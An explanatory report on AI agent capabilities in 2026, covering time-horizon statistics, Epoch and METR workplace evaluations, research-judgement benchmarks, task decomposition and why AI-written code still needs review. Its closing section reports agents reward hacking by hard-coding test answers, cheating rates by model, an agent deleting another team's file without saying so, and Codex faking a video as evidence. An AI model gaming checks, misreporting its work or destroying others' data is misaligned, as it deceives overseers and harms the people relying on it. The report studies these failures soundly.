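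*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that, across 26 AI systems, repeated attempts at the same task tended to all succeed or all fail. This happened in 83% of the sets of attempts, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running a model hundreds of times, which works well for finding proofs, will therefore often fail on a task that the model can't do.

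The same pattern helps a firm that wants to leave some tasks unchecked, because the model gets some tasks right every time. But the firm can't identify those tasks from the time horizon, which averages over all of the tasks.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

Time horizons are calculated on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228-task set. They estimated each task's difficulty for the AI systems that tried it, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time, instead of the straight line METR had assumed on the logarithmic scale.

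The line was close to straight, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI, however long they took a person. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

This criticism mostly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems in the data, METR's method and the new ones gave nearly the same curve. Nguyen and Fithian also don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

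Their warning about longer tasks matters more now. METR's earlier set stopped at about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether the straight line continues beyond that. If there is another flat stretch, say between one week and one month, a modest improvement could greatly increase the horizon, while in a steep stretch real progress would barely change it.

Outside software, the time a task takes a person may also be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study in which human time had little relation to AI success at understanding videos, and a study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a broad range of paid work. A person may need all day to transcribe interviews that software can transcribe in minutes, but only five seconds to see that a colleague is upset, which may be harder for software.

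### From test tasks to a company's own work

METR's original tasks are cleaner than most jobs. They come with complete instructions, and a program can score the result. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, but they were improving on messy tasks about as fast as on clean ones, with no sign of a plateau.

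People who already know a project are also much faster than the people METR timed. Kwa and colleagues found that on some of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio held for longer work, a task that takes an outsider 40 hours would take an insider about two to eight. A model's time horizon should therefore look much shorter to a manager who compares the model with an experienced employee.

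OpenAI has tested agents on its own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue.

In November, a second OpenAI report on research acceleration examined where the agents' performance remained uneven. Udinmwen (2026) gives the main results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Reluctance to use agents probably doesn't explain the remaining human work, since some researchers were spending up to $23,000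 a day on them.

The September announcement and the November figures are compatible, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail more than half of those that take an afternoon. For someone deciding whether to let it work unsupervised, its success rate matters more than the longest task it has finished.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that results like these contradict the forecasts people make from METR's chart. Naam estimated the time horizons that METR's trend would imply for the models OpenAI and Google use internally. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own measurements and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models available in September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's figure works out to about 12 minutes.

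These ratios are less reliable than they look. Naam didn't have METR measurements for these models and estimated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The difference between insiders and outsiders could also explain much of the gap. Contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than researchers who know the code, so if OpenAI based its task times on such researchers, adjusting for that difference would reduce a ratio of 33 to between about 2 and 7.

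In a reply to critics, Naam also addresses the impossible tasks that employees sometimes request, such as fixing a bug that doesn't exist. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its measured 80% horizon would therefore be much shorter, even if it were very good at every possible task.

Naam argues more convincingly that a chart of test tasks can't show how useful an agent will be at work. OpenAI's figures suggest that the kind of task matters at least as much as its length. An agent that passes 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another needs far more supervision on the second, and an average time horizon doesn't show this difference.

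### Work judged as an employer would judge it

Epoch's tests come closer to an ordinary job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), by Hong, Burnham and Bye, describes how six leading models did on tasks from five areas of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves. Epoch graded the results against a rubric listing what it would expect from a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

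Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%. This doesn't mean they could take over 65% of the work, since a report with a sound analysis and a misleading conclusion still has to go back to its writer. The models may also have earned most of their points on the easier items. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

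In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study, on other language models. It set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have noticed the limit, raised it and started again, but GPT-6 Astra treated the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

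This mistake is harder to handle than a crash because the experiment ran to the end and produced numbers. A program that checked only whether the files were complete would probably have passed it. Someone had to find 22% suspicious and look for the cause. An agent can recover from errors it notices, but this one missed the error and based its conclusion on it.

Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a chart with too much information to communicate anything well, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one from the same request. A program could check that the numbers are right and the colours match the examples, but deciding what to leave out depends on what the reader needs to learn.

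Epoch had already removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because AI had become too good at it. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Removing such tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also means the 65% covers only the remaining tasks, and it makes the models' average look worse than their performance on Epoch's work as a whole.

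The distance from 65% to an acceptable result is hard to judge. If a task had ten rubric items that all had to be met, a model with an independent 65% chance of meeting each one would meet all ten about 1% of the time. That would rise to about 60% if the chance per item were 95%, and to about 90% if it were 99%. Real items aren't independent, but the example shows how a model could improve for years without finishing a task acceptably, then become usable quite suddenly. Hong and colleagues expect AI to take over tasks one by one as it reaches an acceptable standard on each.

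Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two newer models and four others, and none had met the employee standard by November. The two newer models had the highest scores at the time on Epoch's own capabilities index, which covers a broad set of tests, but they still could not do Epoch's work alone.

Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, and its staff wrote both the tasks and the rubric. The Remote Labor Index covers far more kinds of work, with 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. In its 2025 results, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. In about 46% of the failures, the work was below a professional standard, and in about 36%, the files were incomplete or unusable.

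Models have improved a great deal since then, so 2.5% is a baseline and probably far below what the best agents could do now. The reasons for failure are still informative. An incomplete or corrupted file is easy to detect, and an agent could learn to check for it. But Epoch found that newer models also produce work that is complete and still not good enough.

### Can models judge which research is worth doing?

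Choosing what to study is among the most open-ended kinds of work, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

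METR also reported progress on test design. A year earlier it had rated the best models "clearly below the bar", but it now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The two findings are consistent only if the bar is somewhat lower than producing a test that METR would actually use. The improvement is still evidence that models have kept getting better at this kind of work.

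*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement more directly by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's margin over chance was about a third of the human margin.

With so few pairs, even the 60% score may overstate the model's ability. It means about 55 correct choices, and random guessing would produce at least that many roughly 4% of the time. The chance is higher when researchers test several models and report the best score. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, which makes it less likely that the original 60% reflected a dependable skill.

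The 77% for humans also shows that experts often disagree about research ideas. The scores measure agreement with experts, not whether the proposals would succeed, since nobody carried out all 184 to find out. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks when it disagreed with them. But this seems unlikely to explain scores near chance, because a good judge should still agree with the experts on the clearer cases.

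*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported a much more favourable result. In its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent always ran the experiments, to separate skill at choosing them from skill at programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

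Beating the best attempt is stronger evidence than beating an average expert. But using computing power efficiently is only one part of good research. The tasks were also set in advance, so Opus 5.5 didn't have to decide whether they were worth doing.

Feedback is the most plausible reason the two tests give different results. In *TasteVal* the model runs an experiment, gets the result and uses it to choose the next one. A bad guess uses some computing power, but the model can learn from the result. In *TASTE* it has to compare two plans without seeing how either turns out. No study has yet tested this explanation by giving the same models the same research questions with and without experimental results.

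If it is right, a model could run a research project well once someone has chosen a good question, and still be bad at deciding which projects to fund. METR (2026) made a similar distinction in its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. It considered the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results but thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

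### Is the gap between checkable and open-ended work growing?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on new capabilities.

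Such a gap is unsurprising, because developers can train models on checkable answers far more easily than on work that somebody has to judge. The evidence from 2026 leaves little doubt that it exists. Models that proved famous conjectures, or that came from the same companies in the same months as those that did, could not produce an acceptable piece of work for Epoch.

Whether it is growing is much less clear. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. But Kwa and colleagues saw similar trends on clean and messy tasks up to 2025, and METR's ratings for test design have risen within a year. *TasteVal* also shows very fast growth on research tasks that are open-ended but give regular feedback.

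These findings are hard to compare because they use different scales. A horizon can double indefinitely, but a rubric score can't go above 100%, so the horizon will appear to grow faster even if both reflect the same improvement in ability. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Epoch gives each new generation of models the same kind of work and grades it to the same standard, which should eventually help, but its October and November tests are too close together to show a trend.

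## Why do programmers still have to break the problem down?

Programmers who hand work to agents still break problems down for two reasons. First, agents often fail at very long jobs, so programmers give them the work in parts that a person or a program can check. Better models are quickly reducing the need for a person to divide up the work. Second, agents don't know what the customer or employer wants until someone tells them, and better models help much less with this.

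### What the user supplies before any code exists

Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an agent, "Let customers export their data." A current agent could probably build a working export button from that one sentence, but it would have to make a dozen or more decisions, and the owner would care a great deal about some of them.

The shop's database holds names, addresses and orders, and perhaps also a fraud score and staff notes such as "argues about every refund". Does "their data" include the notes? If five people at a company share one account, may each of them download the others' orders? EU law gives people a right, with some exceptions, to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Leaving out the notes may break that law, but including them may reveal something about another person. An agent can look up the law, but it can't decide how much legal risk the shop will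 accept, and the owner has to answer to the regulator.

The owner would be happy never to hear about many of the other decisions, such as which software library writes the file.

| Decision | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Which fields to include | With the owner, within the limits of the law |
| Who may download data from a shared account | With the owner |
| How long to keep the finished file | With the owner, or in a written privacy policy |
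| How the shop confirms a customer's identity | In the existing code |
| Which library to use and how to arrange the files | In general programming knowledge |

Somebody then has to divide the work into parts and put them in order. A sensible plan would be:

1. Write down the permitted fields and who may request them.
2. Collect one customer's records from the database.
3. Turn the records into a file.
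4. Build the download page, with an identity check.
5. Delete each file after a week.

A mistake in the list of fields would carry over into every later part, so the list comes first.

The user also has to define what counts as done. "The export works" is too vague for a program to test. A testable requirement is that a customer with 10,000 orders gets a complete file within ten minutes, with nothing in it from any other account. A test program can create two fictional customers, export one customer's data and search the file for the other's. But the tests depend on decisions about what the export should contain. If the agent wrongly guesses that staff notes belong in the export and bases its tests on that guess, every test will pass and the shop will send the notes to its customers.

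When the goal is a number, the user can leave out the plan. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents look for ways to train a language model in as few steps as possible, without telling them what to try. The instructions set a target for the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times, with random starting points it couldn't change. A program that the agent couldn't edit accepted the claim only if the average loss beat the target by a small margin, which left about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Prime Intellect had to add constraints to the rules after models abused gaps in earlier versions.

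### Why splitting a job helps

Splitting a job makes an unreliable agent more reliable only if something checks the parts. An agent that finishes a 40-hour job half the time, with the same risk of failure in every hour, would finish a four-hour part about 93% of the time. If nothing checked the work between parts, the chance of ten such parts in a row all succeeding would be 0.933¹⁰, which is 50% again.

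Now suppose a check after each part catches every failure, and the agent gets one more try at any part that fails. Each part would succeed about 99.6% of the time and the whole job about 96% of the time, and the agent would do an average of 43 hours' worth of work. A second try at the undivided job would raise the success rate only to 75%, and the agent would do an average of 60 hours' worth of work.

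The calculation optimistically assumes that failures are random. Agents tend to fail repeatedly at the same tasks, and when that happens someone has to divide the part differently or do it by hand. But an agent that could write a good plan and run its own checks would get the same benefit without a person to divide the work.

### Who makes the decisions in practice

The best data on how people and agents divide decisions come from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the study mentioned earlier, which covered 235,000 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and classified them as planning or execution. Planning covered what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done, while execution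 covered choices such as which files to change and what code to write.

The 70% includes planning that an agent could have done. In the export example, whether to include staff notes and whether to build the file immediately or overnight would both count as planning, but an agent could settle the timing. Some users also handed most of the planning to Claude. When Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per user message, compared with about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

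Anthropic also had a model rate how well each user knew the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating was based on how precise the user's directions were, what the user asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python can rate as an expert by stating exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and spotting the month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language is a beginner at that task.

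Users with more of this knowledge succeeded more often. A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the user had achieved the goal and the transcript contained hard evidence, such as passing tests.

| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
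| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

These rates compare sessions that match on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working knowledge of the problem was nearly as useful as mastery.

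Having a job in software mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though this may be partly because managers are more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

Around 30% of sessions were verified successes. Many of the others ended without hard evidence of success, but didn't necessarily fail. Novices may be less likely to run tests or save their work in a way that leaves such evidence, which would exaggerate their disadvantage. They did worse on partial success too, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

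A more serious problem is that a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user whose session goes smoothly may look more knowledgeable than one who spends an hour dealing with error messages. The raw figures on how much work Claude did per message also overstate the effect of expertise. Experts' messages led to 12 actions on average and novices' to five, but after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work and other differences, each step up the expertise scale added only 9%. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% in the raw figures.

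The study covers one company's product, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone later used the code. The study also left out non-interactive use, in which a program starts the agent and no person exchanges messages with it. Such use makes up a substantial share of activity, and it probably involves the least human planning from one task to the next, so the 70% likely overstates how much planning people do across all uses of the agent.

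### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), tracked how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without their approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Over a similar range, the share of turns (stretches of work between two user messages) that people interrupted also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

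People can trust an agent more and also interrupt it more, because once they let it run, they have to interrupt it to change its course. When they approve every action, they can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt.

With practice, people may also notice trouble sooner, and experienced users may attempt harder work that needs more correction. Some of the rise in automatic approval could come from the product itself, which required users to grant permission by default at the time. New users may not yet have found the setting to change this.

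Experienced users interrupt single turns only four percentage points more often than newcomers, so The Decoder was fair to stress that they don't intervene much more often on that measure. But a typical session has about four turns. If interruptions fell evenly across turns, newcomers would interrupt about 19% of their sessions and experienced users about 31%.

Claude also stops on its own to consult the user, and does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for these stops.

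| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | The user's preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts about how the software was behaving |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A clear goal |
| To request missing passwords or other access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

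Nearly half of these stops, the 35% and the 13%, were about what the user wanted. A model with better judgement could make some of the choices between approaches itself, but it would still have to ask for a password it didn't have, however well it planned.

People's reasons for interrupting Claude are harder to interpret. The most common, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections, a category that combines information Claude had no access to with mistakes it made. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements halfway through.

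Agents seem to need less steering as they improve. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff build the product and were getting better at using it, so these changes weren't all due to the model. Across all users, the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' habits were changing too.

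The approval figures are already out of date. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that people had been approving 97% of the agent's permission requests. The company has now made a mode with far fewer requests the default on most of its plans, so letting the agent run is no longer much evidence that a user trusts it.

### Agents that plan for other agents

If breaking a problem down is just another skill, agents should be able to learn it. Many already divide work among other agents, as OpenAI's model did for one of its proofs. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, Jozefiak (2026) describes a personal set-up in which Anthropic's Fable model directs the work and smaller models carry it out. On Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Claude Opus 4.7 had written. Fable 5 scored 91 out of 100 on the same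 test, close to the 96 that Every uses as its reference for a human senior engineer.

Some of the projects that agents completed in 2026 were very large, including the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem described earlier. BestHub's *Claude Fable 5 Real-World Test Shows Bigger Lead on Complex Tasks* reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to convert a program of 50 million lines in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months. That account is second-hand and gives no detail about how much people prepared or corrected.

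Smaller firms have had similar experiences. *Our first real test of Fable 5*, by the software agency Pixelhop, describes a single session that added 39,371 lines of code. The agency estimated that this replaced three to four weeks of a senior developer's work, at a cost equivalent to about $476. Line count is a poor measure of value, since a worse programmer may need more lines to do the same job, but nobody could have directed that much code line by line in an afternoon.

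The formal proof and the Stripe project also differed from the shop's export in that people had finished specifying the result before the agents started, in Fermat's case decades before. The agents working on Fermat's theorem had a published proof to follow and Lean to check their work. In the Stripe project, the converted program was supposed to do what the old one did, so most questions about what was right could be answered from the old one.

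Tests of long programming jobs from the first half of 2026 were less encouraging. In February, every agent tested in *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) passed fewer than 20% of the tasks, and the paper identified planning and execution as the main weaknesses. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 jobs that took an average of 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt. The leading agents solved fewer than 30% of the jobs, and in about 14% of attempts the agent tried to cheat the test. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and the later versions of Fable, so they are better evidence of what agents found hard then than of what they still cannot do.

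### MirrorCode and the value of a complete specification

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* benchmark, developed with METR, comes close to isolating the planning skill. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code or using the internet. The 25 programs include file utilities, compression tools and software for biologists. The agent gets the documentation and some example tests, and can run the original program any number of times to check its output.

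Nobody divides the job into parts for the agent. As Epoch AI explains, the original program, its documentation and the examples together are a precise specification, but the agent has to devise the structure of the new program itself. To pass, the new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent never sees about a third of these tests, so it can't pass by memorising the answers.

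At the benchmark's launch, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. Even failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. All three models now have stronger successors. Epoch has also made its leaderboard harder by dropping the small programs, so scores there aren't comparable with the launch figures.

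In the best-known case, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines with more than 40 commands. It took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. The attempt failed under the benchmark's rule because the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and got one rare case of date handling wrong. For most purposes that is a success, and the agent had made its own plan. Another attempt ran for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600.

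The programs are public, so the models may have seen the original code during training. Epoch found that the models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they apparently had memorised. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, although it may have helped.

Agents scored much worse on a similar benchmark, *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), which also asked them to rebuild programs from their documentation and behaviour. None of the nine models tested fully succeeded on any of the 200 tasks, and the best one passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of the tasks. Some of the programs, such as the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg, are far larger than MirrorCode's. MirrorCode also gives agents example tests and very large budgets, currently up to 10 billion tokens per attempt. These differences probably explain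 much of the gap, though nobody has run the two benchmarks under the same conditions.

Yang and colleagues also found that the models tended to put a whole program into a single file. Human programmers usually divide a large program among many files so that they can change one part without reading the rest. A program can therefore pass its tests but be hard to change later because the agent broke it down poorly.

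MirrorCode is good evidence that people won't always have to divide up the work. It is much weaker evidence that agents can do without people's decisions, because the original program already contains years of them. An agent can find out what gotree does with an empty file by running it. The shop owner's agent has no finished export to run, so it can't check this way whether the export should include staff notes.

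### What people add when the goal is already clear

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which people worked with agents on a clearly defined goal. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up one script that fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model a little further. METR randomly assigned each participant either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

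In this design, everyone gets an AI model and only the model varies, so nobody has to give up AI to take part. That requirement weakened METR's earlier trials, which compared programmers working with and without AI. In a study that began in August 2025, AI changed the working time of newly recruited developers by only about 4%, and the margin of error included zero. METR (2026) thought AI was probably speeding people up by then, but that the experiment was missing many of the developers and tasks with the most to gain.

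The figure of 1.8 compares two teams that each include a person, so it measures how much more useful the newer model is to someone working with it. It doesn't measure how much the person contributed, which would require comparing each team with the same model working on the script alone. The task would suit that comparison because a program can time the script and the person has few preferences the model would need to be told. Any human contribution would have to come from skill, such as knowing which improvement to try first.

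### What a better model still can't know

An agent can fail because it lacks an ability or because it lacks information, and the remedies are different. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Claude moved the robot behind the ball but couldn't control it well enough to knock the ball back to the start. A researcher with robotics experience programmed the fetch successfully. The goal needed no explanation, so Claude lacked an ability rather than information, and a better model may well have that ability.

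An agent could be an excellent programmer and still get the staff notes in the shop's export wrong. Some of the information it lacks may be written down, for instance in a privacy policy or in old emails about a complaint, and an agent with access can find it. A good model can also guess what an owner wants. It has read about thousands of similar shops and will often be right, as an experienced employee would be.

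Whether the agent should guess or ask depends on what a mistake would cost. If its best guess is right with probability q, a wrong guess costs W and a question costs the owner a in time and attention, asking is worthwhile when:

(1 − q)·W > a

If a question costs $5 and a wrong date format in the file would cost $20 to fix, the agent should choose a format without asking whenever it is more than 75% sure. If giving the wrong person access to a shared account would cost $50,000, it should ask unless it is more than 99.99% sure. Better models will guess right more often and need to ask less, but with that much at stake they would have to predict what the owner wants almost perfectly. They would also have to estimate accurately how likely they are to be wrong, which machines don't always do well.

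Sometimes the information doesn't exist yet. The owner may never have thought about shared accounts and may form an opinion only after seeing a first version. People often find out what they want by seeing a result, so those who change the requirements halfway through a session aren't necessarily careless. An agent can speed this up by building three versions in an hour, but the owner still has to look at them and choose.

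Programmers don't have to do this part of the work. The shop owner is better placed than a hired programmer to decide what customers may see. Anthropic's data suggest that people who know their own problem can now direct an agent nearly as well as software engineers can. Anthropic suggests watching whether the advantage of knowledgeable users shrinks, which would be a sign that models had begun to supply that judgement.

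## Why does code written by AI still have to be checked?

Suppose an online shop gives 10% off orders of £100 or more. An AI agent writes code that applies the discount only to orders over £100. It also writes two tests, one for a £50 order, which should get no discount, and one for a £150 order, which should get one. Both tests pass, but a customer who spends exactly £100 pays the full £100 instead of £90.

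Tests try only some of the inputs a program could receive, whereas a proof checker can confirm that a statement holds in every case. Mistakes often occur at boundaries, so for a boundary at £100, a careful programmer would test £99.99, £100 and £100.01. A computer could also try many random totals in very little time. If orders range from 1p to £200, there are 20,000 possible totals, and about 60,000 random tests would have a 95% chance of including exactly £100.

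Both methods work only if the result is compared with the right answer. An agent that misreads the request can build the mistake into its tests, as with the staff notes in the shop's export. If a test requires full price for a £100 order, the wrong code would pass and the corrected code would fail.

One remedy is to have someone else write the test. In September 2026, Simon Willison and Alex Garcia fixed a series of security flaws in Datasette, Willison's open-source tool for publishing data. For most of the flaws, one of them created a test that exposed the problem and the other made the fix, each using agents running different models.

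Language models also tend to write weak tests. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu quotes the compiler engineer Em Chu, who says the tests are usually "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". In Luu's experience, people who praise these tests had done almost no testing before, while people who care about testing find them marginally useful at best.

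Good code can also fail tests. OpenAI points out that the tests written for a change to an open-source project often check for that particular change, so a different solution that works just as well can fail them.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't good enough

METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. The patches addressed 95 real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to determine whether a patch is correct. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed those tests.

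The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 patches written by people that the projects had already merged into their main code. They accepted only 68% of these, so maintainers' decisions are far from consistent. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Without it, they accepted only a third to a half of them. The baseline comes from just 47 patches, so the true baseline rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

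Many of the rejected patches fixed the reported problem but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. Others broke another part of the program, and some didn't fix the problem, despite passing the tests.

These results probably overstate how much AI code a maintainer would reject today. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Each model also got only one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

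A team can also turn some of its standards into automatic checks. Willison quotes the programmer Geoffrey Huntley, who wanted agents to use a particular library for reporting errors. Written instructions didn't always work, so Huntley added a program that blocks any change that bypasses the library and tells the agent to use it. This works for a rule that a program can check, but not for a complaint such as "this is far more complicated than it needs to be".

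Security flaws are especially easy to miss with tests, because a program can do everything its users want and still be open to attack. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's account of reviewing code with several models, describes a change that let one user read another user's files. A file path containing specially encoded slashes could lead outside the permitted folder. A test that opens ordinary files would pass, and somebody would have to think of the attack to write a test for it.

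### When the agent cheats

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. This is the reward hacking that METR has to screen out when it measures time horizons. In the discount example, the agent could write code that recognises the £50 and £150 test orders and returns the expected prices without implementing any rule. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that people or language models usually have to inspect the work to find such cheats, and that both can be unreliable.

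In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. How often it happens varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model with the highest rate.

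| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with the scoring. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent would have passed a test that measured only the free space.

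If these rates held in a company that gave agents 1,000 tasks a day, the best model would cheat about 8 times a day and the worst about 628 times, so even the best would regularly produce bad changes. The real numbers could be quite different, because they depend on how many of the company's tasks offer a shortcut.

AI agents cheat more when they see other agents do it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

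Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Teams that let agents learn from one another's work should therefore consider removing rejected cheats from the record as well as blocking them.

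People also need to check the evidence an agent provides for its own work. In 2025 Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and produced a video that showed the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had faked the video by building an artificial browser environment that made the bug appear. Someone who had only watched the video would have accepted the answer. The model is old by now, and we can't tell from one incident how common this is.

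### What checking costs in time

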